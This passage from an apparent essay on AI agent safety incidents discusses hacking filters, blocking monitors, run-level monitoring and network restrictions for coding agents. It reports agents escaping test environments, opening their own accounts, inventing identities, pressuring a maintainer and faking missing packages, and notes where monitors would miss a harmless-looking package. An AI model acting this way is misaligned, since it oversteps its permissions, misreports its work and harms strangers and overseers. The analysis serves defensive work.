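The filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products would have stopped all three runs almost immediately, because the prompts described a hacking exercise. Even without the prompts, the filters flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript. They would be much less useful against an agent that publishes a harmless package, because there would be no hacking to detect.

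The blocking monitors that Anthropic built in August reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. When a monitor detects an attempt to escape from a test environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A monitor that also read the model's reasoning did worse. However, Anthropic designed the blocking monitors with these incidents in mind and gives no error rates. They would also be unsuitable for most coding agents, which are supposed to have some internet access.

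Monitoring whole runs might be particularly useful against an agent that opens its own account, because it can detect a long series of failed registrations. After a long-running model took unwanted actions during internal use, OpenAI paused access to it and then added this kind of monitoring, as *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes. The company also gave users more control over what the model was doing.

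### What the restrictions cost

Most coding agents need packages to do their work. If a user turns off network access in Claude Code's cloud version, installs fail. The usual compromise is to install everything during setup and then disconnect the agent. Anthropic saves the prepared machine and reuses it for about a week, so setup runs less often. But developers can't always predict which packages a task will need, and an agent that discovers a missing one halfway through has to stop or improvise. SetupX often faked missing packages, so an agent without internet access should have a clear way to report that it is stuck.

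A read-only mirror avoids much of this problem. Running one is routine for a large company but a lot to ask of a student or a volunteer maintainer. A setting that allows downloads and blocks uploads would serve them better. Codex comes closest to this with its limit on request types, and it would help if the other products offered the same limit and turned it on by default.

Restricting network access makes safety tests less realistic. AISI gave its agents internet access partly so that they could download tools and partly to match what a human attacker can do. A mirror or a download-only connection would have let them download tools while preventing most of their actions on GitHub. But AISI would not have seen what the agents do with an open connection, including inventing identities and pressuring a maintainer.

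Testers can instead simulate the internet, although the results are then weaker evidence of how a model behaves in the real world. I think this is acceptable in most tests, because the alternative is to let an agent experiment on strangers who never agreed to take part. Testers who want to see whether an agent will publish a package can give it a private registry that they control, and delete whatever it uploads before anyone else has a copy.
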